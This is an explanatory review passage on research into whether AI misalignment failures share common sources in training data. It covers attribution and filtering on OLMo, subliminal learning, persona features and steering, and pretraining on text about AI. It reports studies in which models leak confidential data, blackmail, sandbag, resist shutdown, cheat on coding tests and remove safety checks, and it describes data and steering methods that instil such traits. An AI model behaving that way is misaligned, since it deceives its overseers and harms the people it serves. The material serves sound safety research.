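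The paper presents the harmful behaviour as a discovery of this method. Goodfire's own account, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, is more careful. The researchers first noticed the behaviour in a collection of real user prompts, and they do not claim that clustering alone would find it again, because the harmful block also contains ordinary harmful requests. A person still has to read each block and decide what it means.

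The grid can help show whether failures share an origin because it compares many behaviours at once. Two failures with the same source would have high scores in the same columns. Bold formatting and harmful compliance score high in different columns, which suggests that they came from different preference pairs. Nobody tested this by retraining, for example by checking whether a model trained without the 30,000 pairs still used bold. The scores measure resemblance, so the grid would miss a pair that causes a failure without resembling it.

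### Six of seven behaviours survived filtering

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda supervised the second attempt, in which Rosser and Lee worked on the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after midtraining and trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the full fine-tuning set. They then picked seven behaviours that were more common after this training than before it:

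- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's position
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

Most of these behaviours are habits rather than failures, but the same method would apply to sycophancy. A judge model scored each behaviour on 100 questions.

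Rosser and Lee ranked the examples using four attribution methods: EK-FAC influence functions, a comparison of activations, a judge model that read every example, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise the behaviour). For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with random removal, then repeated the process with the top 25%.

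With 10% of the examples removed, no method beat random removal on any behaviour except refusal, and at 25% the targeted deletions still had little effect. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, paired the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet after the researchers deleted 2,500 examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

They also deleted data in successive steps, using the judge model to rank examples for the both-sides habit. The habit became rarer, but it became just as rare when they deleted random data. One deletion, with examples chosen by the probe, appeared to reduce the ethical-frameworks habit, but it caused the general damage described earlier. The model never properly turned into an assistant, and it scored like the midtrained model on the other six behaviours too.

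Editing the data worked no better than deleting it. When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training examples, the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This result is surprising enough to need replication.

Attribution was affordable. EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 chips, and only the judge model cost more. Retraining took most of the time and money. Four methods, seven behaviours and two removal sizes require 56 retrained models, not counting random baselines or repeats. The single experiment with successive deletions took more than two hours per curve.

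### A control with known bad data

Poor rankings might explain the failure. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose half of the mixture to delete, then retrained and measured misalignment.

| Method | Bad examples deleted, of 6,000 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
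| Nothing deleted | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of the source | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge model found nearly all the bad advice, and filtering with it removed the misalignment completely. EK-FAC was little better than chance, since a gap of 1.8 points is about the size of the sampling error with 800 answers per model. The activation comparison deleted fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so it matters which bad examples remain.

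The control shows that at least one of the methods can work, but it is much easier than the real task because half the data was bad, the bad data all came from one source, and a reader can see what is wrong with it. A method that passes this test might still miss 50 scattered examples among 25,000, and would have nothing to find if no particular examples were responsible.

### Training on code alone

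A second experiment suggests that no particular training examples were responsible for most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee went back to the midtrained model and trained it twice, once only on coding problems and once only on reasoning and science problems. Both resulting models picked up most of the habits, including the liberal lean and presenting both sides. Using bold text and validating feelings were less pronounced, and refusal did not increase.

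The coding problems were enough to produce a political lean, though no sensible attribution method would have blamed them for it. This redundancy goes further than in the bad-advice data, where a random 5% of the examples was enough, because the coding problems have nothing to do with politics.

Refusal showed the pattern expected of a behaviour that can be traced to training data. Training on coding problems did not produce it, deleting the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding the top 25% of those examples to the coding data brought it back. It is the only one of the seven behaviours for which Rosser and Lee have evidence from both deleting and adding examples.

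### Behaviours that come as a bundle

Rosser and Lee prefer the explanation that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's midtraining data includes worked reasoning and conversations with an assistant, some of them from the collection that the Allen Institute later adapted for fine-tuning. The model could learn one or more assistant personas from this text, including their formatting, manners and politics. Fine-tuning would then mostly teach the model to play the persona consistently. Any examples of an assistant at work, including solutions to coding problems, would bring out all the persona's traits.

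The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that used no training data. The researchers started the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which is how it often starts anyway when the model behaves like an assistant. This moved the model towards the fine-tuned one on most of the behaviours, and closed the gap entirely on some. Fine-tuning can hardly be the origin of behaviours that the midtrained model shows when given its first word. A gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, and the word had no effect on refusal.

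This also helps explain the success on OLMo 2. Before preference training, that model almost never gave harmful answers to the test prompts, with or without the extra instruction, so the preference data must have taught it to. In OLMo 3, refusal was the only behaviour that neither the opening word nor the coding data could bring out, and the only one that filtering could remove. Filtering seems to work when the model didn't have the behaviour before the training stage being filtered. However, both successes involve refusing or complying with harmful requests, so it could also be that this kind of behaviour is easier to trace than others. The habit of validating feelings fits the rule badly, because fine-tuning did seem to teach it and filtering still failed.

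If the bundle explanation is right, it creates three problems for tests of a common origin.

The first problem is that two failures can rise and fall together because both belong to the persona, even if no training example concerns either. In an invented example, a model acts as an assistant in 80% of its answers after full fine-tuning and in 60% after fine-tuning on less data. It flatters the user only when acting as an assistant, and then half the time. Flattery therefore falls from 40% to 30% of answers when the data shrinks, and every other trait of the persona also falls by a quarter. A researcher who looked only at two failures would see both fall and conclude that the deleted data was their common source.

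A harmless control behaviour would expose this error, because its rate would also fall by a quarter. Rosser and Lee dealt with it more directly by having a judge rate whether each answer was usable as an assistant's answer, and comparing behaviours only among the answers that passed. The judge passed 14.5% of the midtrained model's answers, 49% of their fine-tuned model's and 98% of the published OLMo 3 model's. Since about half of the fine-tuned model's answers failed, this kind of error could be large.

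The second problem is that an overlap test on the fine-tuning data would miss the source, as it would for personas formed in pretraining. Deleting some of the midtraining text means repeating midtraining and every stage after it.

Third, the failures that most concern developers may not be part of the bundle. The seven behaviours are mostly ordinary assistant manners. Sycophancy could plausibly belong with them, but resistance to shutdown might belong to a different persona or to none, and this experiment provides no evidence about that.

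Rosser and Lee tested whether the persona comes from midtraining by skipping that stage. They fine-tuned the model as it stood after pretraining, which needed four times as much training before it behaved like an assistant. If the persona comes from midtraining, filtering should work better on this model, and training on coding problems alone should produce less of each habit. Filtering 10% of the data made the model validate feelings somewhat less. The model trained on code alone lagged further behind the one trained on everything, but it still showed most of the habits. The web text used in pretraining may already contain enough examples of assistants for the model to learn the habits, or something in the fine-tuning data may teach them after all.

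### Signals spread over all the data

The rival explanation is that fine-tuning does teach the behaviours, with every example contributing a little. Each coding solution might push the model very slightly towards a liberal lean through word choice or style that no reader would notice. Deleting the top 10% of examples would then have about as much effect as deleting a random 10%, which is what Rosser and Lee saw.

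Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that data can carry a trait invisibly, an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 such sequences and other animals. In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

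A filter that searched the examples for mentions of wolves would find nothing to delete. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal depends on the tokens where the student would have predicted a different number from the one the teacher wrote. Leaving those tokens out of training removed the effect. So a signal spread over thousands of examples can still depend on identifiable tokens within them, and an attribution method that scored tokens instead of whole examples might do better.

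Nief and colleagues also argue that subliminal learning is fragile. It depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many weights the fine-tuning can change. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at low and high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also requires the same context in training and testing. The student that named wolves half the time did so only 12.9% of the time when they removed the short standard instruction that had preceded every training example. However, they worked only with open models, and Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public.

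Rosser and Lee used LoRA at rank 64, within the range where Nief and colleagues saw strong effects for several animals. If hidden signals explain why Rosser and Lee's filtering failed, filtering might work better in a developer's full training run than in this small imitation. Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so it can't explain every trait that survives filtering.

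A related effect, phantom transfer, has no such requirement. Draganov and colleagues (2026) reported that a teacher instructed to favour something passes the preference to students from other model families, even after another model has paraphrased the whole dataset. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, looked for a similar effect in agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by running tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent at work. In some steps, the agent took a harmful action to finish its task, such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini removed every harmful step to make a second version of the data. A third version was harmless from the start. Dixit then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each version and placed the models in a scenario where they could leak confidential information.

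| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps changed almost nothing. Data that was harmless from the start caused much less leaking, so something about the harmful version survived the filter. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent is spread through the whole record. However, about 11 of the 20 points of the total rise also appeared with the harmless Gemini data, so much of the effect does not depend on harmful intent.

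Some of what survived may be visible in the text. The prompt for the harmful version asked Gemini to give the agent tools for checking permissions, licences and free resources, and the prompt for the harmless version did not. The filter's instructions told Gemini to leave the opening message of each record, which lists all the tools, unchanged. The filtered records therefore probably still describe an agent equipped to look for obstacles. Dixit checked the tool names and found none suspicious, and leaves open whether the signal lies in the wording or in the order of the steps.

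In the same experiment, blackmail rose from 0.6% to 1.7% with the harmful data and to 2.6% with the filtered data, but it did not rise with the harmless data that raised leaking. Scheming against developers stayed at zero throughout. Leaking and blackmail therefore seem to come only partly from the same source, although rates this low are weak evidence. The experiment is also limited because each scenario used a single prompt and all the training used LoRA.

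For a test of common origin, a spread-out signal is in one way worse than a bundled persona, because lists of top examples would be meaningless whether or not they overlapped. Having a model with different habits write the same coding solutions could help distinguish the two explanations. This should change what the student learns if a hidden signal in the answers teaches the habits, but it should matter little if a persona supplies them, as long as the solutions still read like an assistant's.

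### Filtering with a forecast

The evidence against filtering isn't conclusive. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts, before training, which failures a dataset will cause, and used the predictions to clean the data. A language model reads samples from the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how strongly the data pushes a model towards each of 16 failures, such as sycophancy or deception. A simple statistical model then combines these scores with other information, such as how often each failure emerged in earlier experiments, to estimate the probability of each failure. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it did not, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

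To filter the data, another model rereads each example alongside the forecast and deletes the example if it shows one of the predicted failures. The cycle repeats until no failure looks more likely than it would be after harmless training.

Removing the blamed examples worked when the researchers had planted harmful ones. They added 100 examples of sycophantic business advice to 900 ordinary conversations. After the system deleted the examples it identified, training added 26% less misalignment in one model and 59% less in another than it did without filtering. The researchers measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions and averaged it over 15 types of failure, so the reduction might come mostly from sycophancy or from many failures.

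From 1,000 ordinary conversations with nothing added, the system deleted 244. The table gives the average rise in misaligned choices, in percentage points, for this deletion and for deleting 244 at random.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

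Filtering did better than random deletion on two models and worse on the third, but Chen and colleagues point out that most of these differences are too small to matter in practice. They also had an auditing model hold long conversations with the GPT-4.1 versions, and filtering made no clear difference. When known bad examples were mixed into the data, the filter caught only 21% of those in which the model deliberately underperformed, compared with 2% without the forecast.

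These results agree with Rosser and Lee's more than they contradict them. Both groups could remove a known block of bad data, and both struggled with ordinary conversations. Chen and colleagues also started from finished assistants, which already had whatever persona midtraining and fine-tuning had given them, so they were not trying to remove that persona's habits.

The forecasts provide some indirect evidence that failures have common origins. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured many failures each time. They used each dataset's highest score for any failure to estimate how broadly it would corrupt a model. This highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. Once the forecasting model included it, adding the score for the specific failure did not improve the predictions. Datasets that push hard towards one failure therefore tend to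 cause others, as we would expect if the failures had a common source.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the specific scores and the highest scores had a correlation of 0.97. The model that did the scoring may have given each dataset similar marks for everything. The forecasts also lost the most accuracy when the researchers left out how often each failure had emerged in earlier experiments, so some failures emerge far more readily than others whatever the data. All of these scores apply to whole datasets, not to individual examples.

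## Tracing persona features back to web text

The OLMo experiments suggest that fine-tuning often brings out behaviors a model already has. The documents behind a failure may therefore be in the pretraining data, where removal tests take the most compute. Vetter and colleagues at the University of Bonn used a method that takes less. They identified internal features that control emergent misalignment, searched a million web documents for text that activates those features, and fine-tuned models on the text they found.

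### Finding the features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into recognisable features. It rebuilds the activations from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given word. Each position in the list is a feature with its own fixed direction in the activations.

The researchers used four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice in the same field. The bad advice led to misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the good advice at most 0.4% of the time. They then ran both versions of each model on 44 prompts and calculated

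shift of a feature = (its average activation after bad advice) − (its average activation after good advice)

Features about medicine in general rose in both versions and cancelled out. Most of the features with the largest shifts still had no visible connection to misalignment and tracked things like the structure of a conversation. The researchers therefore read short descriptions of the features, mostly written by a language model, and picked about 30 per model by hand. They favoured descriptions that mentioned harmful content, manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules.

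They tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations at every word:

steered activations = activations + α · direction of the feature

They increased α as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Of 126 hand-picked features, 25 made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "uncensored" or "evil". It produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice. The effect was weaker in the smaller models, where the best feature reached 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen, compared with 27% from bad advice in both.

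Steering in general does not explain these results. For three of the models, the researchers also steered 50 features picked at random from those with the largest shifts. These produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the hand-picked features.

Steering could also reduce misalignment. Turning down a Gemma 2 feature for villainous declarations of power cut misaligned answers from 17–28% to below 1% in all three fields. But a feature that can produce misalignment isn't always the one through which fine-tuning causes it. Turning down Qwen's strongest feature reduced misalignment from legal advice only from 21% to 18%.

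### What kind of text activates them

For the search, Vetter and colleagues sampled web pages from an open corpus released with Olmo 3, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. They scored every page for 23 of the 25 features:

score of a page = average activation of the feature over all the words on the page

This took up to eight days for Gemma 3. The top 1,000 pages for each feature fell into three broad groups:

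- **Villains.** These pages include role-play and descriptions of fictional characters who manipulate and dominate others, many of them from fan sites.
- **Domination and harm.** This group covers coercive control and submission. It includes first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who describe harm as self-defence.
- **Rhetoric.** Sarcasm features responded to mockery and irony on almost any subject, and jailbreak features to pages about getting around restrictions. For some of these features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top pages.

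Wang and colleagues had found that similar text activated persona features in GPT-4o. Their "toxic persona" feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and another feature responded most to long passages of satirical bad advice.

A filter based on these features would delete survivors' accounts of abuse along with villains' speeches, and the sarcasm features would make it delete ordinary opinion writing.

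To check the ranking, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one feature at a time. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But they don't report the same test with random pages. The fine-tuned models often wrote text that resembled web pages, so features that respond to web prose might have become more active after training on almost any sample of the web.

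### Fine-tuning on the pages

The most important test was whether the pages could cause misalignment. For one feature in each of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama, the researchers filtered the top 50,000 pages with language models, had a model write a question that each remaining page could answer, and kept the best 1,000 pairs. They then used GPT-4o-mini to make two versions of the data. For the reformatted version, it removed menus, bylines and other web page clutter, with instructions to keep the content and tone. For the synthetic version, it read each page and wrote a new question and answer on the same theme.

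The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with the percentage of incoherent answers in brackets. All rows use the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The first four rows use 1,000 examples, and the last uses 5,400.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages that activate the feature, reformatted | 2.3 (73) | 4.6 (32) |
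| Human-written pages chosen at random | 3.8 (66) | 1.7 (37) |
| Synthetic pairs based on pages that activate the feature | 6.3 (16) | 10.4 (10) |
| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 3.8 (9) | 4.0 (9) |
| Bad advice (range over three fields) | 17–28 (7–15) | 25–35 (4–7) |

The human-written pages mainly made the models incoherent. With half as many pages and a tenth of the learning rate, both Gemma models stayed coherent, but less than 1% of their answers were misaligned.

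Incoherence makes these rates hard to compare, because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, choosing pages by feature made no consistent difference. Pages that activate the feature produced about 9% misaligned answers in Gemma 2 and 7% in Gemma 3, while random pages produced about 11% and 3%.

The synthetic pairs did better. Across two models and two learning rates, 5.2% of answers were misaligned when the pairs came from pages that activate the feature, compared with 2.3% when they came from random pages. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the pages' content contributed more than the format and the model's phrasing. Their results support this for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2, where random pages account for 3.8 of the 6.3 percentage points. The researchers also note that their significance test is optimistic because each rate comes from eight questions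 and one fine-tuned model.

Synthetic pairs based on Gemma 3's pages also misaligned Gemma 2, by up to 10.8%, compared with at most 7.1% for pairs based on Gemma 2's own pages. The themes therefore carry over between at least these two models.

It's unclear whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their question-and-answer format or because a model wrote them. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the format is not enough. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data that included wrong answers to mathematics questions. The model quickly became incoherent, and when they stopped training before that happened, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. Models trained on human answers that GPT-4o had slightly edited were less incoherent and less misaligned. This doesn't settle the question, because a mistake in mathematics is not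 malicious advice.

Length could also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* found that apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared after controlling for response length. A fair comparison would use human-written answers that match the synthetic ones in length, format and harmfulness.

### Did different failures lead to the same documents?

Vetter and colleagues don't report how many pages the lists for different features have in common. They could have calculated this with almost no extra computation, because they ranked the same million pages for every feature of a model. Chance would produce about one shared page, as in the invented example, so a large overlap would have been easy to see.

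But the lists would not have represented different failures very well, because the researchers chose the 25 features using a single misalignment rate on eight questions. Steering did produce different kinds of bad answer. On one prompt, the three strongest Gemma 2 features led to dreams of world domination, moralising about gender, and calls for collective action. Flattering the user and resisting shutdown do not appear in any of the 25 descriptions.

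Wang and colleagues came closer to linking features to particular failures. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a satire feature could cause factual errors. In a separate experiment, they looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o learned to cheat on coding tests. A "deception" feature and a "description of crimes" feature each increased the same three failures: confidently answering questions that require tools the model doesn't have, removing safety checks, and inventing facts about events after its training ended.

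Combining the two studies would give a better test of overlap. A researcher could find the features behind each failure, rank the same documents for each feature, and compare the lists with those for unrelated features. But features that point in similar directions would still retrieve similar pages, and Wang and colleagues found that the features that most strongly controlled misalignment were more similar to one another than random features were.

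### Text that activates a feature and text that creates it

The retrieved themes partly reflect how the researchers chose the features. They looked for feature descriptions that mentioned manipulation and harmful personas, and those descriptions largely summarise the text that activates each feature, so the search unsurprisingly returned text about manipulative villains. It is more informative that steering these features caused misalignment and that some of them responded to a style rather than a subject.

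The corpus is also a stand-in for the four models' pretraining data. The developers have not published that data, so outsiders cannot check whether the models saw these pages. Taking equal numbers of pages from each topic gives rare topics far more weight than they have on the web.

A more basic problem is that a high activation does not mean a document taught the model anything. Suppose a famous villain's speech appears on thousands of websites. The trained model can predict it almost perfectly, and the feature is active throughout, so the speech ranks near the top. But training on another copy would barely change the model, because it would produce almost no gradient. An unfamiliar story in which the feature is only weakly active might change the model much more. The score used here is close to the vector filter, the fastest and crudest of the methods Kowal and colleagues compared.

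In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ranked training data by its estimated effect on parts of a network. They replaced the behaviour f in the influence function with a measure of how well one component does its job. They studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the same word earlier. Their models were small (14 to 160 million parameters), so repeating part of pretraining was feasible.

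In the smallest model, the most influential examples for three induction heads overlapped strongly with one another, and much less with those for three unrelated heads. Removing up to 10% of the examples, chosen by influence, delayed or weakened the induction heads, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. Changing the data based on the most influential examples for one induction head also changed the other two. These experiments combined a controlled overlap test with a removal test, but they involved copying, not a failure.

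Even so, the deleted examples were not the only source of the heads, which eventually became about as strong without them and still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the critical period. Applying the method to a 7-billion-parameter model took 384 hours of computation on A100 chips, without any retraining. The researchers tried it on sparse autoencoder features only as a preliminary demonstration.

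Fine-tuning is also a poor imitation of pretraining. Vetter and colleagues trained a finished assistant on 1,000 pages, whereas in pretraining, a model whose behavior is not yet settled sees such pages scattered among trillions of words. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that the synthetic pairs may identify that persona efficiently. If so, human-written pages could have created the persona during pretraining even if fine-tuning on them is a poor way to bring it out.

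Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide some evidence that personas form in pretraining. They looked for internal directions representing four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Such directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens, and could still steer the finished assistant. This suggests that the text needed to form them is common, since a small slice of the corpus contained enough of it.

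The traits developed at different speeds. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one still had little effect by the end of pretraining. The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so later documents continued to shape them. These results don't identify the documents that created any trait, or show whether two traits came from the same documents.

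Vetter and colleagues say the direct test is to remove the retrieved documents from pretraining, or add them, but they did not have the computing budget. Olmo 3 would be a natural model for this test because its training data and checkpoints are public. Other researchers have run experiments of this kind with text about AI.

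## Pretraining with and without text about AI

Text about AI is an obvious candidate for a common origin of AI failures. Developers train models on the same novels, essays and research papers about AI, which often describe machines that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown, and then tell the models that they are AIs. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, this text makes models behave like the machines it describes.

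Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, named the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He argued that a capable model trained on essays warning of AIs with bad goals is more likely to develop such goals itself. He proposed that researchers measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies at a small scale, and that a company then try the remedies at a large scale. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he describes the effect as still "pretty hypothetical".

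### Arguments over the hypothesis

Part of the early evidence came from Anthropic's 2023 study, in which a science-fiction scene with Hal ranked near the top of the passages for an answer refusing shutdown. In the discussion of TurnTrout's post, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the next passage in the ranking was about a man dying of thirst who faces a snake. That passage involves no machine, so a model could learn about self-preservation without fiction about AI. Schoen thought removing such fiction might help with a narrower problem, in which a model does one bad thing and then keeps misbehaving because it is now playing a misaligned AI.

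If Schoen is right, a model may learn each failure from ordinary human writing, and text about AI may only teach it to combine those failures in one character.

Another commenter, Raemon, expected the effect to matter only for early systems, because a far more capable one would work out deception for itself. He also wanted AI systems to know about these failures so they could help prevent them. TurnTrout replied that he wasn't proposing to hide anything. A developer who trains a model on more mathematics than code is not hiding code from it, and a model can know that AIs might deceive without having a strong tendency to deceive.

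Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with the post but worried that people would use it to blame those who warn about AI. TurnTrout added a note telling readers to change how AI is trained and leave human conversations alone.

One proposed remedy is to give the assistant a new name that appears in the training data only as a good character. The commenter aggliu warned that this might strengthen the "Waluigi effect", the idea that a model that learns a good character also learns its opposite. A jailbreak could then bring out all the bad behaviours at once. TurnTrout asked for evidence, and aggliu cited emergent misalignment.

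The discussion also included a real case of a model absorbing stories about misaligned AI. Anthropic had published experiments in which a fictional chicken producer, Jones Foods, supposedly helped train its model Claude. An early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods as if the company were part of its history. This shows that a story can shape what a model believes about itself, but not that the story made the model behave worse.

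AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts the basic idea but doubts that it matters much in practice. It argues that the effect usually occurs only when the text is extremely prominent in the training data and the model gets little or no later training against the behaviour.

### Four versions of one corpus

Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed, as far as possible, only in their training text about AI. Each one went through 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

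- The unfiltered model got the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model got the corpus without most of its text about AI.
- A third model got the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
- A fourth got the ordinary corpus plus the same amount of synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs.

The filter used a blocklist of words. It removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer". It also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. To keep the corpus the same size, the researchers repeated some of the remaining documents.

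Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from documents about AI risk. They are 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Other scenarios cover deception, power seeking, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and a model preserving its own goals. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

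Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. For each one, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries, and explained why the AI chose as it did. The other 1,503 questions, called the held-out questions, came from an AI safety textbook and had no documents written to match them.

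Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of H100-class chip time, which Tice and colleagues price at $35,000. At that price, the twenty training runs in the hypothetical removal test would cost $700,000, while twenty runs at the scale of Olmo 3 would cost $55 million. The synthetic text added little to the cost, at about $500 per billion tokens.

### Results before post-training

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, before any post-training. Each figure is an average over eight versions of the prompt, with the two options in both orders.

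| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs | 9 | 6 |

The filtered model made the misaligned choice less often on both sets of questions, as the hypothesis predicts for ordinary web text. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions.

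The results for the documents about misaligned AIs fit the hypothesis less well. Adding about 5 billion tokens of these documents raised the rate by only six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the held-out questions. If the AI text in the ordinary corpus accounts for 18 points on the held-out questions, adding these documents should have raised the rate there too. The ordinary corpus might already contain so much such text that more makes no difference, or the filter might have lowered the rate for some other reason.

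Guessing would give 50%, and so would always picking the first option, because every question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model, at 45%, and the model with added text about misaligned AIs, at 51%, are both close to that. Of the four models, the unfiltered one was the most inclined to choose by position, so some of the gap between 45% and 31% may reflect how decisively the models answer. This inclination was modest for most prompts, so it probably can't explain the whole gap.

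### Did one change in the data move every failure?

Because the questions cover many failures, the study could have directly tested whether those failures share an origin. But Tice and colleagues average the results over all the questions, and for individual topics they report only how often each one occurs. The average alone doesn't show whether filtering reduced every failure. For example, if a tenth of the questions with matching documents were about sycophancy, and the filtered model still failed 45% of them, a fall to about 29% on the others would still give the observed average of 31%.

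The results are more informative for one other model, which Tice and colleagues made by training the finished unfiltered model on a further billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AIs. It chose the misaligned action on 0.9% of the questions with matching documents, or about 24 of 2,671. Even if all 24 were about one topic with 500 questions, the rate for that topic would be about 5%, so every common topic must have had a low rate.

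Those documents covered every topic, however, with thousands written for each question. The failures could have disappeared together because the mixture contained documents that addressed each one separately. The held-out questions make this explanation less likely, since the rate on them fell to 0.6% without matching documents. But the textbook and the articles discuss largely the same risks, so a question about deception in one set has many relevant documents from the other.

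Claude labelled each question with one to three topics, and the researchers released the questions and the models. Anyone could therefore compare the filtered and unfiltered models separately on sycophancy and on self-preservation, using almost no computation.

A similar fall on both would still leave two doubts. The filter removed nearly a tenth of the corpus, but a claim of common origin has to be about a much smaller set of documents. Also, in every question an AI reads about a dilemma and picks an action, so a question about sycophancy measures whether the model predicts that an AI would flatter. A model could answer it well and still flatter users in conversation.

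### Personality tests and bad advice

The same models also answered about 8,000 questions on personality traits, and here the filter had the opposite effect. The questions cover the dark triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, along with five ordinary traits such as agreeableness. In one question, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as payback, and two of the four answer choices suggest ways to do it.

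The filtered model scored higher on the dark traits than the unfiltered one, even though it chose misaligned actions less often. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an AI behaves, so its answers were closer to guesses. If so, text about AI teaches models some good conduct along with the bad, and it can't be a simple common source of both groups of failures, because removing it made one group rarer and the other more common.

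Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy as well as their rate of misaligned choices, even though these documents were about high-stakes dilemmas, not personality. The documents hardly affected the five ordinary personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences in the dark traits.

After post-training, Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. For example, the filtered model recommended strictly enforcing gender roles after it was fine-tuned on the medical advice. So emergent misalignment doesn't seem to require text about AI, or at least no more of it than got past the blocklist.

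Many of the pages that activated persona features in Vetter and colleagues' search were about human villains and abusers, which the blocklist did not target. The fine-tuned models also chose misaligned actions much more often on the two-choice questions. A model can therefore fail the same questions for reasons that have little to do with stories about machines.

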